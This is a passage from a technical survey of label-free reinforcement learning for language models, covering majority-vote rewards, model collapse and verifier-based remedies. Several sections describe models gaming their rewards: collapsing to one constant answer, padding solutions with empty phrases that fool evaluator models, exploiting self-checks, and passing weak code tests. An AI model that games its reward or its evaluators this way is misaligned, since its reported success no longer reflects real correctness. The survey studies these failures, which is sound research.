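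Models vary widely in how long they can train before collapsing, so He and colleagues propose using collapse as a test. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the number of steps a model trains with majority-vote rewards before reward accuracy falls below 1%. They argue that a model whose confidence better predicts correctness will take longer to collapse and should also benefit more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The test could help developers choose a model before doing a full training run.

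Once all the responses to a problem agree, their rewards are either all right or all wrong, so reward accuracy equals label accuracy. If the model had merely settled on its initial majority answer to each problem, reward accuracy would equal the share of problems for which that answer was correct. Reward accuracy falls below 1% only if nearly every label is wrong, as happens when the model gives the same answer to every problem. The 1% threshold therefore mainly detects the kind of collapse that the prompt-by-prompt theorem leaves out, although He and colleagues cite that theorem as the basis for their measure.

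Seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps when trained with single-problem updates, which bring collapse forward. Models that lasted longer generally gained more on AIME 2024 from a full pass through the DAPO dataset with gold rewards. This step count, called the Model Collapse Step, predicted the gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, a common measure of how much room a model has to improve. Changing the number of responses or the size of the updates altered when the models collapsed but largely preserved their order.

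By their estimate, the test used at most 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs with gold rewards.

However, there are only seven models, and they fall into two separate groups. Three collapsed within 22 steps, and four lasted at least 112. A strong correlation could come mostly from the difference between the groups, so the measure may be much less useful for choosing between two good models. The gains on AIME 2024 also depend on only 30 problems.

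He and colleagues say that the test needs no true answers, but their formula for reward accuracy compares each self-made reward with the gold reward. Someone without labels would need a different sign of collapse, such as the share of unrelated problems that receive the same majority answer. They didn't test any such sign.

The Model Collapse Step is also a poor signal for when to stop training a model meant for use. Accuracy peaks well before reward accuracy falls to 1%, at which point nearly all of the model's final answers are wrong. Shafayat and colleagues instead used a small set of labelled problems to find the peak, which came at about the same step on all their test sets.

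## Which changes make training more stable?

The simplest remedy for collapse is to stop training before it happens. Shafayat and colleagues needed true answers for only 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems, to find when performance peaked, but someone training on new questions may have no labels. Most other remedies change the training itself and need only the model's own outputs.

### Training on easier problems

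Shafayat and colleagues suspected that hard problems make a model more likely to abandon what it knows and give answers that merely agree with each other. So they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the easiest third of DAPO. They measured difficulty either with labels, by the share of responses that were correct, or without them, by the share that gave the majority answer. With either selection, the model completed three passes without collapsing and did about as well as one trained with gold rewards on all of DAPO. Qwen3-14B-Base also stayed stable on these problems, although they were selected using the smaller model's responses.

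Easy problems may help mainly because they soon stop teaching the model anything. On the subset selected by correctness, the average self-made reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.9. Shafayat and colleagues trained with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If a share p of N responses agrees with the label, the positive advantages add up to about

N·p(1 − p).

This is 0.25N when half the responses agree, but it averages at most 0.09N when average agreement is 90%. The pressure towards agreement is weaker but has the same direction. Shafayat and colleagues accept that collapse could still happen with longer training.

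### Stricter rules for the vote

A program can keep hard problems but give no reward when the majority is weak. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a method, SCRL, which has separate rules for right and wrong answers.

1. The program accepts the leading answer as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 votes, it needs at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five.
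2. The program marks an answer as wrong if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and the responses that reached it had at least average token entropy. The entropy condition protects rare answers that the model reached with confidence.
3. An accepted answer earns a reward equal to its share of the votes. An answer marked as wrong earns its share minus 0.125, which is always negative. Other answers earn zero, and a small extra term favours responses with low entropy.

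Suppose four of 32 responses answer 1, the other 28 all give different answers, and half of those 28 have high entropy. Ordinary TTRL gives each of the four an advantage of +2.65. SCRL accepts no answer as correct, but it gives each of the 14 high-entropy responses a reward of −0.094. GRPO still compares every response with the group's average, so each response that answers 1 gets an advantage of +0.88 (leaving out the small entropy term). SCRL therefore reduces the push towards the weak majority by about two-thirds, but it gives the same advantage to the 14 rare answers it did not penalize.

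The table shows pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with 32 votes per problem. TTRL's figure on Minerva is its peak before accuracy fell.

| Test | Before training | TTRL | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 16.8% | 26.9% |
| AMC | 34.0% | 65.7% | 66.9% |
| MATH-500 | 46.5% | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| Minerva | 10.1% | 14.5% | 41.6% |
| GPQA | 23.0% | 25.5% | 25.4% |

SCRL's average lead of 7.7 points comes mostly from Minerva, where TTRL failed. Without Minerva, the lead is 2.8 points, mostly from solving three more AIME problems. SCRL seems to help a lot when ordinary voting fails, but very little otherwise.

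The negative labels seem to matter more than the strict rule for positive ones. Removing the negative labels lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score on AMC from 41.5% to 37.7%, while removing the strict rule raised it slightly, to 41.8%. On AIME 2025, removing either part lowered the score, but the differences were only one or two problems.

Strict rules for accepting answers can also leave a model with too little to learn from. On Minerva, Qwen2.5-3B reached 29.5% with SCRL and 31.6% with TTRL. Yan and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the physics knowledge for these problems, so its answers were scattered. Correct answers also came in several numerical forms, which split their votes. As a result, SCRL often accepted no answer.

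SCRL also preserved more variety than TTRL. Qwen2.5-3B solved 67.5% of AMC problems within 16 attempts before training on AIME 2025, compared with 54.2% after training with TTRL and 60.2% after training with SCRL.

### Bias and noise in the vote

A vote can be wrong because the model favours a wrong answer or because a small sample happens to miss the answer it favours. Wang, Wang and colleagues separate these two errors for problems with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the answer the model gives most often in the long run is wrong, and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that a limited vote picks the other answer. The chance of a wrong label is then

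(1 − B)·V + B·(1 − V).

If V is 10%, the label is wrong 10% of the time when the model favours the right answer and 90% of the time when it favours the wrong one. Taking more votes reduces V, which helps only when the model favours the right answer. We can use the model's outputs to estimate how sensitive a vote is to the sample, but generally not to tell whether the favoured answer is right (B = 0) or wrong (B = 1), because a confident majority looks equally reliable in both cases.

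Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore designed PC-Dr.DPO to address only the noise. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other.

1. The model writes 32 responses to a problem.
2. The program chooses a pseudo-label. In the full method, it adds up how much the last update raised the log-probability of each response, and selects the answer with the highest total. It uses an ordinary vote in the first step.
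3. The program forms eight pairs, each with one response that agrees with the label and one that doesn't.
4. It calculates κ, the share of responses that give the most frequent answer, and sets β = 2κ.
5. It weights each pair in proportion to ν^(1/β), where ν measures how strongly the model has come to prefer the agreeing response since the start of the step.

Suppose two pairs have ν values of 0.6 and 0.4. If 75% of the responses agree, their weights are 57% and 43%, but if only 25% agree, the weights are 69% and 31%. When fewer responses agree, more weight goes to the pair that needs less correction, which limits the size of the update. The effect is small in this example, since the upper limit on the update falls by only about 5%. All pairs also start each step with ν at 0.5, which gives them equal weights, so the weighting matters only after the first updates within a step.

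The experiments suggest a larger benefit. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 42.0% on AMC and 72.3% on MATH-500 when β was constant, and 45.8% and 73.3% when β depended on the vote.

In 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other methods. Two of those 24 were ties in which every method collapsed. Wang, Wang and colleagues scored the model at the end of training, so the collapses are visible in the results. RENT, which rewards low token entropy, collapsed in 11 combinations, TTRL in three, and PC-Dr.DPO in two.

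They also found that larger votes made progress on AMC steadier, whereas He and colleagues found that more responses per problem made training collapse sooner. The results are compatible. More votes remove random changes in the labels, which smooths training on a small test set, but they also strengthen the push towards agreement, which eventually harms training on a large pool.

### Labels from rephrased questions and earlier models

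If the current model's vote is unreliable, the labels can come from somewhere else. Co-rewarding, a baseline in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses consensus across paraphrased versions of a question. This makes a mistake caused by one wording less likely to become the label, although rephrasing would not correct a misconception about the subject. TTVS also uses variants of the test questions.

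Rephrasing has not reliably prevented collapse. In the experiments by Wang, Wang and colleagues, Co-rewarding collapsed in three of the 30 combinations, as often as TTRL did, and beat TTRL in only two. Ye and colleagues found Co-rewarding about two points better than majority voting on average for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but slightly worse for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

Another version of Co-rewarding takes its labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. The labels can still improve, but a sudden change in the model doesn't immediately change them. PC-Dr.DPO has a similar safeguard for individual problems. The first time all the responses to a problem agree, it saves them. If a later label for that problem differs, it ignores the label and trains the model to imitate the saved responses. This safeguard raised the final MATH-500 score of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct from 56.3% to 58.4%,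 but it would also preserve a wrong answer if all the responses had once agreed on it.

### The dispute over frozen labels

The most cautious choice is to take all the votes before training and keep the resulting labels fixed. When Shafayat and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as with continually updated labels. They concluded that updating the labels may bring little benefit and can contribute to instability.

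Wilson and colleagues conclude the opposite, that labels must come from the current model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes for 20 steps, then labelled its responses once with its own majority answers and once with the original model's. The table compares the update from each set of labels with the update from gold rewards.

| | Current labels | Frozen labels |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct label | 35% | 33% |
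| Share of the gold update delivered | 98% | 63% |
| Misdirection, relative to the gold update | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Angle from the gold update | 14° | 25° |

The frozen labels were almost as accurate but produced much less of the gold update. Wilson and colleagues link this to sharpening, because the model's votes had become more concentrated since the start of training.

Both findings can be true because Wilson and colleagues compared single updates at one point in a 26-step run, while Shafayat and colleagues compared whole runs, in which collapse began only after several hundred steps. Wilson and colleagues also never trained a model on frozen labels. An update that delivers 63% of the gold direction has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, so training can still reach a similar score, but more slowly.

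Frozen labels also remove the incentive to give every problem the same answer. A model that always answers 1 gets the full reward when labels are updated, but with frozen labels it is rewarded only on problems for which the original model's majority answer was 1. If that was true of 3% of the problems, the average reward would be 0.03.

Frozen labels keep the original model's mistakes. TTRL's largest gains over the first vote depended partly on labels that improved during training, and frozen labels can't improve. They therefore seem better suited to long training on a large pool, while labels from the current model seem better suited to short runs in which the votes are improving. Nobody has yet compared the two on the same model in both conditions.

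### Choosing which tokens to train

In the science experiment described earlier, a model derived the right result and then wrote 0 as its final answer. Ye and colleagues designed OM-GRPO to prevent this kind of shortcut. The reward still depends on the final answer, but the update skips the tokens inside the answer box, so training changes the reasoning and formatting without directly making any particular answer more probable.

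Each response's main reward is the share of responses that give the same answer, as in EMPO, and a response with a readable boxed answer gets an extra point. To make the shares more reliable, the program also prompts the model with pairs of its own solutions and asks for a short final answer to the original question. These answers count toward the shares, but the model isn't trained on them. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so this adds many votes without generating more long solutions.

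Ye and colleagues trained three models on the 7,500 MATH problems and tested them on nine benchmarks, including tests of programming and general knowledge. The table gives average scores, using the best checkpoint for methods that collapsed.

| Model | Before | Majority vote | Co-rewarding | OM-GRPO | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 34.7% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
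| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 30.5% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

OM-GRPO scores within a point of training with the gold reward for all three models, and its accuracy did not collapse during training. It beats the next-best label-free method by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Ordinary voting would have given much of the same benefit with a labelled validation set to find the best checkpoint, so the advantage of OM-GRPO is that the choice of stopping point matters less.

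Masking the answer keeps training from directly teaching the model to give the same answer to every problem. The model could still learn reasoning that leads to the same number each time, because training still reinforces whatever text comes before a popular answer. Such reasoning is harder to learn than always putting the same token in the answer box, which may explain the added stability.

SPINE also selects which tokens to update. According to Yan and colleagues, it updates only high-entropy tokens, where the text could branch in different directions. A final answer usually follows from the reasoning with little uncertainty, so SPINE probably skips many answer tokens too.

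### Learning from a frozen teacher

TTPO, a method from Wang, Lu and colleagues, treats agreeing and disagreeing responses differently. The student is a Qwen3 model with thinking mode off, and the teacher is the original version of the same model with thinking mode on. The teacher's weights never change.

1. The student writes 64 responses, and the program takes a majority vote.
2. The program selects eight responses for training, half of which agree with the vote.
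3. For agreeing responses, the teacher receives the majority answer in its prompt and computes its own probabilities for every next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, mostly where the student is uncertain or the two differ.
4. For disagreeing responses, training applies GRPO's penalty to half of the tokens. It chooses those that were improbable even though the model had little doubt about what should come next.

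Wang, Lu and colleagues argue that the penalty is safe even when the vote is wrong. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2026, about 85% of the labels were wrong, but about 79% of the responses that disagreed with a wrong label were wrong too. This is the same as the lucky-hit argument and has the same weakness, because the penalty can also apply to any correct responses to those problems.

TTPO did better than TTRL on AIME 2026 and two other recent contests. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score from 38.0% to 45.2%, while TTRL raised it to 40.2%. For Qwen3-8B, TTPO raised the average from 60.7% to 65.3%, and TTRL raised it to 63.0%. Both methods' scores come from their best checkpoints, over 100 training steps for TTPO and 500 for TTRL.

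Most of the improvement seems to come from the teacher rather than the majority vote. On AIME 2026, TTPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 37.8% to 48.9%. Learning without penalties from a teacher that wasn't given the majority answer raised it to 45.7%.

A test with thinking mode off supports the same conclusion. After TTPO training on a separate set of questions, Qwen3-1.7B's average score over five contests rose from 9.5% to 34.7%. The untrained model already scored 34.6% with thinking mode on, so TTPO apparently taught it to reason as well without thinking mode as it already could with it.

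### Is collapse prevented or only postponed?

He et al. combined the settings that had seemed most stable, and training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, which suggests that the remedies only delay collapse. Reports of stable training are hard to compare with this result because the runs differ so much in length.

| Method | Models | Longest training | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third of DAPO | Two Qwen | 3 passes through 5,800 problems, about 1,090 steps | None |
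| SCRL | Three Qwen, two Llama | 80 passes through 30 problems | None reported |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Four Qwen, one Llama | 80 passes through 1,351 questions, about 3,400 steps | 2 of 30 runs |
| TTPO | Three Qwen | 100 steps | None reported |

The run on the easiest third of DAPO lasted about as long as one pass through the full pool. That is well past the 400 to 600 steps at which accuracy on the full pool peaked, but only slightly past the 1,000 or so at which He et al. saw collapse. TTPO's 100 steps are too few to test whether training stays stable. Its published scores, like those of the baselines for OM-GRPO, come from the best checkpoints, which allows a fair comparison of peaks but hides any later decline.

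PC-Dr.DPO has the best evidence of lasting stability. Its longest runs used the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. In that setting, TTRL collapsed with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9%. PC-Dr.DPO ended at 45.8% and 45.3%, slightly above where each model had started. The two methods differ in training algorithm, label selection, weighting and saved answers, so we can't tell from this comparison which change prevented the failures. Long training can also help without these changes, as TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 72.4% to 76.1% on the same questions.

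The reward rules give reason to expect that these methods postpone collapse to a constant answer rather than prevent it. A model that answered 1 to everything would still earn the highest possible reward under SCRL, OM-GRPO or ordinary voting on easy problems. Under PC-Dr.DPO, unanimous answers produce no preference pairs, so training would stop and only the saved responses could move the model away from that answer. These methods make a constant answer harder to reach, but they don't lower its reward once the model gets there. With frozen labels, a model would not gain reward by switching to a constant answer.

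No method based only on the model's outputs can be expected to correct a wrong answer that most of the outputs confidently agree on. PC-Dr.DPO collapsed on AIME 2025 with both Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Wang, Wang and colleagues closely examined an AIME 2025 run with the Qwen model. Almost none of the labels were correct at any point in the run, yet agreement among the responses rose steadily towards 100%.

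## Do checks from outside the model solve the problem?

A majority vote can't detect a wrong answer that most of the model's responses share, because the vote comes from those same responses. An outside check can detect it if the check's result doesn't depend on how often the model gives that answer.

Such checks are practical because testing an answer is often easier than finding it. In an example from He and colleagues, finding a formula for an integral can be hard, but a program can test a proposed formula by evaluating it at a few points.

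Youden's index, J, is the share of correct responses a check accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. For a majority vote, J can't be above zero when the majority answer is wrong. A check that accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones has a J of +0.7, whichever answer is more common. But training changes which wrong answers the model gives, and if the model learns to give ones the check accepts, the 20% rises and J falls. A useful check therefore has to be independent of the model's confidence and keep rejecting wrong answers as training changes them.

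### Asking the model to check its own answer

Self-verification is the least independent check, since the same model writes the answer and judges it. A study by He and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 3, 3 and 7 to make 24 as 3 × 7 + 3. A solution takes some searching to find but only a little arithmetic to check.

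He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. After writing a solution, the model answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and that answer determined the reward. On 1,000 separate puzzles, both models did much better than when the reward was average log-probability. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200, which the researchers attribute to the model exploiting its own checks. It then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the gold reward kept rising.

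The method depended on how well the model followed the checking instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%. Countdown solutions are unusually easy to check, because a few lines of code could check every one without error.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) applied a similar idea to school mathematics, where checking an answer can take nearly as much work as solving the problem. The method, RLME, prompts an evaluator model with the question, the solution and "Is the answer correct?", then uses the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. With Qwen3-4B-Base as both generator and evaluator, accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with rewards based on the known correct answers.

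With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the drop in accuracy. Most of the evaluators rewarded the same empty phrases.

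A few true answers helped more than extra evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the questions, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. So few may have been enough because RLME doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which means a question has a large effect on training when the evaluator firmly rejects some responses. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 90% to 0.1%, the reward falls from −0.1 to −6.9.

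### Using a second model

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward a response for being probable under a second model, the verifier, whose weights stay fixed. The method doesn't need a final answer to compare, so it also works for open-ended requests. If π is the model in training and φ is the verifier, the expected reward for a whole response y is

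E[log φ(y)] = −KL(π‖φ) − H(π).

Maximising this reward moves the model towards the verifier and also lowers the model's entropy. Without other constraints, the best policy would always produce the response to which the verifier assigns the highest probability. The reward therefore uses another model's confidence in place of the model's own, and doesn't directly measure correctness. The experiments used a token-by-token version that follows the formula only roughly.

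The researchers trained models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using a larger Gemma model as the verifier. Two commercial language models then compared answers to 805 prompts. Counting ties as half, the trained Qwen2.5-0.5B won 71.4% of comparisons with its untrained version. Two already instruction-tuned models won only 52.5% and 53.3% against their earlier versions.

In further tests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the win rate was 55.8% with a verifier with random weights, 63.0% with the model as its own verifier, and 70.0% with the best verifier from another family. Well over half of the advantage therefore didn't require a second model. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse, but they didn't test long training.

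Developers can also train a verifier specifically to judge solutions. *Continuous Self-Improvement of Large Language Models by Test-time Training* (Moradi, Mudur and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called VDS-TTT, which uses a mathematics verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. The model writes up to 16 solutions to each test question, and the verifier scores them. The program keeps the highest-scoring solution if its score passes a high threshold, and otherwise skips the question. It then fine-tunes a low-rank adapter to imitate the solutions it kept.

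| Model and test | Solutions per question | Original model | Best-scored solution, no training | VDS-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, MATH-500 | 2 | 20.8% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, MATH-500 | 16 | 20.8% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, AIME 1983–2024 | 2 | 14.5% | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, AIME 1983–2024 | 16 | 14.5% | 22.9% | 27.6% |

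With 16 solutions to choose from on MATH-500, the verifier's choice accounted for almost all of the gain, and training added only 0.4 points. Training added more when there were few solutions.

With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, VDS-TTT beat TTRL on AIME 2024 (10.0% to 3.3%, a difference of two problems) and on AMC (38.5% to 32.5%), but lost on MATH-500 (54.2% to 61.8%). The paper gives VDS-TTT's average as 38.3%, but the three scores average 34.2%. Moradi and colleagues warn that the verifier may be unreliable outside mathematics. Even within mathematics, a second model can share the first one's misconceptions, in which case its score won't reveal the error.

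### Running the calculation

T³RL, introduced by Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, adds code execution to TTRL's vote.

1. A language model turns the reasoning in each response into a short Python program.
2. An interpreter runs the program. The response counts as verified if the output equals its final answer.
3. Each verified response gets ω votes and every other response gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and training continues as in TTRL.

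In the earlier example of eight rollouts, the wrong answer 42 had three votes and the correct answer 17 had two. If both responses ending in 17 pass the check and none ending in 42 do, 17 wins when ω is above 1.5. If one response ending in 42 also passes, ω must be above 2.

T³RL's average score on three tests was 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than TTRL's for five models with one to four billion parameters. The headline improvement of 31.6% is a relative gain on AIME 2024, where the score rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, or by one and a half problems. Liao and colleagues took TTRL's scores from the original paper where they could, so differences in setup may explain some of these small gains.

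Running the code can miss errors because the program is a translation of the response. If the response misreads the problem or starts from the wrong equation, a faithful program repeats the mistake, and its output matches the wrong answer. The check is therefore better at catching calculation mistakes than errors in understanding the problem.

### Letting a proof decide

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vote only to choose which answer to check. The model writes eight responses to a problem, and a separate system tries to prove that the most frequent answer is correct. If the proof succeeds, responses with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

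The system combines three models with 32 billion parameters each. The first translates the question and answer into a formal statement, the second checks that the statement means the same as the original, and the third tries up to 16 times to prove it. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so an invalid proof can't pass.

However, a proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a question asks how many positive integers have a square below 10. The answer is 3, but if the formal translation leaves out "positive", the count becomes 7, and the system can prove that wrong answer.

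On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that the proof system certified were correct, compared with 75.9% of those that a 72-billion-parameter model approved as a judge. But the proof system certified 88.0% of the correct answers, while the judge approved 96.1%.

False certificates were fairly common among wrong majority answers, where they matter most. At the start of a run with Qwen2.5-7B, 50.9% of the majority answers were correct, and the system certified 53.0%. If 84.5% of the certificates were right, the system certified about one in six of the wrong majority answers. After 400 steps, 67.9% of the majority answers were correct, and the system certified 70.7%. At the same precision, it would have certified about a third of the wrong ones.

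### When the search for a proof fails

A failed search doesn't show that an answer is wrong, since the translation or the proof may simply have been too difficult. JURY-RL then switches to a fallback reward called ResZero. Let α be the share of responses with the majority answer. Those responses and the others receive, respectively,

−cα + cα² and α(zᵢ − z̄) + cα²,

where zᵢ is the share of the other minority responses that agree with response i, z̄ is the average of these shares, and c is 0.01 in the experiments. The rewards always add up to zero.

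Suppose the system finds no proof for 42 in the example with three votes for 42, two for 17 and three other answers with one vote each. After GRPO's scaling, each response ending in 17 gets an advantage of +1.59, each response with a single-vote answer gets −0.99, and each response ending in 42 gets −0.06. ResZero works here mainly as a second vote among the remaining answers, although Chen, Fu and colleagues describe it as a penalty on the unproven majority.

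That second vote usually can't select a correct answer because none of the responses is correct. In the Qwen2.5-7B run, all eight responses were wrong on roughly 78% to 85% of the problems where the majority answer was wrong.

If seven of eight responses agree and the search for a proof fails, the differing response gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, exactly the reverse of TTRL. This helps if the majority is wrong, but the system also fails to certify 12% of correct answers, and in those cases the update strongly reinforces a wrong one.

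If all eight agree, every advantage is zero. A model that answers 1 to every problem would therefore lose the maximum reward it would earn under ordinary voting, but nothing would move it away from that answer.

### How much the proof adds

Chen, Fu and colleagues trained three models on the 7,500 MATH problems and tested them on nine benchmarks, including code and general knowledge. The table gives average scores in per cent.

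| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| A 72B model's answers as labels | 35.1 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| Proof, or no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, or majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof, or ResZero (JURY-RL) | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Gold reward | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

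JURY-RL matched the gold reward on average, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose steadily during training. The table also includes "Proof, or majority vote", which gives a reward of 1 to every response with the majority answer, whether or not the system finds a proof. By the published formula, this is the same as ordinary majority voting, yet it scored seven points lower than voting with Qwen2.5-7B. Unless the code differs from the formula, two runs with the same reward can differ by more than JURY-RL's lead over voting.

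Methods that check answers with proofs also score only slightly higher than the best remedies that use only the model's own outputs. OM-GRPO, which uses no proofs, averaged only 0.2 to 0.7 points less than JURY-RL, which does, when tested on the same three models with matching baseline scores.

JURY-RL's advantage is clearer when the model has several attempts. With 4 to 16 attempts per problem on five mathematics tests, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved an average of 59.4% after JURY-RL, 55.4% after training with gold rewards and 52.5% after majority voting. ResZero may help by preserving minority answers. The paper reports inconsistent results for single attempts on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, gold rewards are 1.5 points ahead of JURY-RL in the detailed results but 1.5 points behind in a summary.

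Chen, Fu and colleagues also trained on the test questions. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 49.8% over five mathematics tests with JURY-RL and 46.2% with majority voting. Three-quarters of the difference came from solving two more problems on each of two AIME exams. With Qwen2.5-7B, majority voting eventually lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC below its starting level, while accuracy with JURY-RL kept rising.

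Proofs make training slower, at least at first. A training step took about 100 seconds with gold rewards and 300 with proofs, but the program saves each verdict and can reuse it when the same answer comes up again.

### Systems that write their own questions

In self-play, one model writes questions and another learns to answer them, so there is no answer key. R-Zero labels the questions by majority vote. It rewards the question writer for problems on which about half of the solver's responses agree, because a vote provides the strongest training signal there. Absolute Zero has the model write programming tasks and gets the answers by running code. If the task is to predict a program's output, running the program gives the right answer even if the solver is confident in a wrong one.

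Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, compare the two systems on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Model | Original | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.8% | 47.9% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.7% | 34.9% | 35.5% |

More reliable labels didn't lead to clearly better scores. But the comparison puts Absolute Zero at a disadvantage, because it trains on code and none of the nine tests is a programming test. Also, Wei and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves but took Absolute Zero's scores from another paper.

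Their own experiments show why voting may cause problems in later rounds. In a version of their system that, like R-Zero, used no record of past errors, the share of correct labels fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth. Adding a record of the solver's errors and a rule that the leading answer must clearly beat the runner-up raised label accuracy to 75% on the same fifth-round questions. With the rule but no record, the system's average mathematics score peaked in the third round and then declined.

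Running code avoids this problem when the program itself defines the answer. But when the task is to write a program, the check is only as reliable as its tests. A function that should sort any list but always returns [1, 2, 3] will pass if the only test input is [3, 1, 2], and training will reward it as much as a correct program.

### When "without labels" stops being accurate

Most of these methods are label-free in the narrow sense that nobody supplies answers to the training questions, though RLME with 1% true answers is an exception. Some of the others use labels elsewhere. Wei and colleagues use 600 labelled questions to choose settings and checkpoints, and Moradi and colleagues propose a stopping rule that compares accuracy between rounds, which requires an answer key.

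Outside knowledge can also enter through the verifier. JURY-RL uses three 32-billion-parameter models to train much smaller ones. Chen, Fu and colleagues describe training on a 72-billion-parameter model's answers as label-free in one place and as supervised in another. "Supervised by another model" is more accurate, because the student uses those answers as it would an answer key.

"Without human-written labels" describes methods that use code execution or proof checking more accurately than "without labels" does. A check that reliably tells right answers from wrong ones provides a ground-truth reward, even if nobody wrote the answers down.

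## Does it work outside mathematics and after deployment?

Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare and questions that have a single correct answer. It works best when wrong answers rarely match each other. Contest mathematics usually meets these conditions, but many other tasks don't. For example, an essay has no final answer to extract, and some puzzles have dozens of valid solutions.

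### Training on programming problems

Certainty rewards don't require comparing programs. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning*, tested four of them: self-certainty, token entropy, log-probability and the gap between the two most probable tokens, each averaged over the whole response. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 6,753 programming problems. For comparison, they also trained it with a gold reward from running each program on test cases.

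On LiveCodeBench, the certainty rewards at first did about as well as the gold reward. Accuracy peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps with token entropy and at 15.1% after 50 steps with log-probability, compared with 15.4% at step 100 with the gold reward. By step 100, responses from the models trained on certainty had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while those from the model trained on the gold reward still averaged about 5,300. The models trained on certainty had largely stopped reasoning at length before writing their programs. With self-certainty, accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200.

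Responses didn't always end up short. In runs of 150 steps or more with the other three rewards, they ended at 8,000 tokens or longer, close to the limit of 8,192, with almost no entropy. A model can raise an average over tokens by adding predictable text, as in mathematics, or by leaving out uncertain reasoning.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether self-certainty training could prepare a model for training with gold rewards. After 50 steps of self-certainty training, 40 steps with gold rewards brought accuracy to 15.1%, about the same as with gold rewards alone. After 105 steps of self-certainty training, the same 40 steps brought it to only 12.0%. Self-certainty training therefore didn't improve the final result, though a short period of it might reduce the number of steps that need test cases.

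Test-time training slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. When Jin and colleagues trained the model on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, response length didn't collapse until around step 70. Accuracy on those problems then fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty but held at about 14% with token entropy. Collapse also came later on small sets of mathematics problems.

The results for other models are harder to interpret. In a version of the experiment with a longer response limit, the small model reached 18.5% with gold rewards, 15.2% with random rewards and at most 14.5% with certainty rewards. Random rewards also did about as well as certainty rewards for a model with seven billion parameters. But self-certainty raised Qwen3-4B to 41.5%, compared with 34.6% for gold rewards. That lead disappeared on newer problems, where the scores were 26.3% and 26.5%. Jin and colleagues didn't try random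 rewards on Qwen3-4B, so we don't know how much of its score came from self-certainty.

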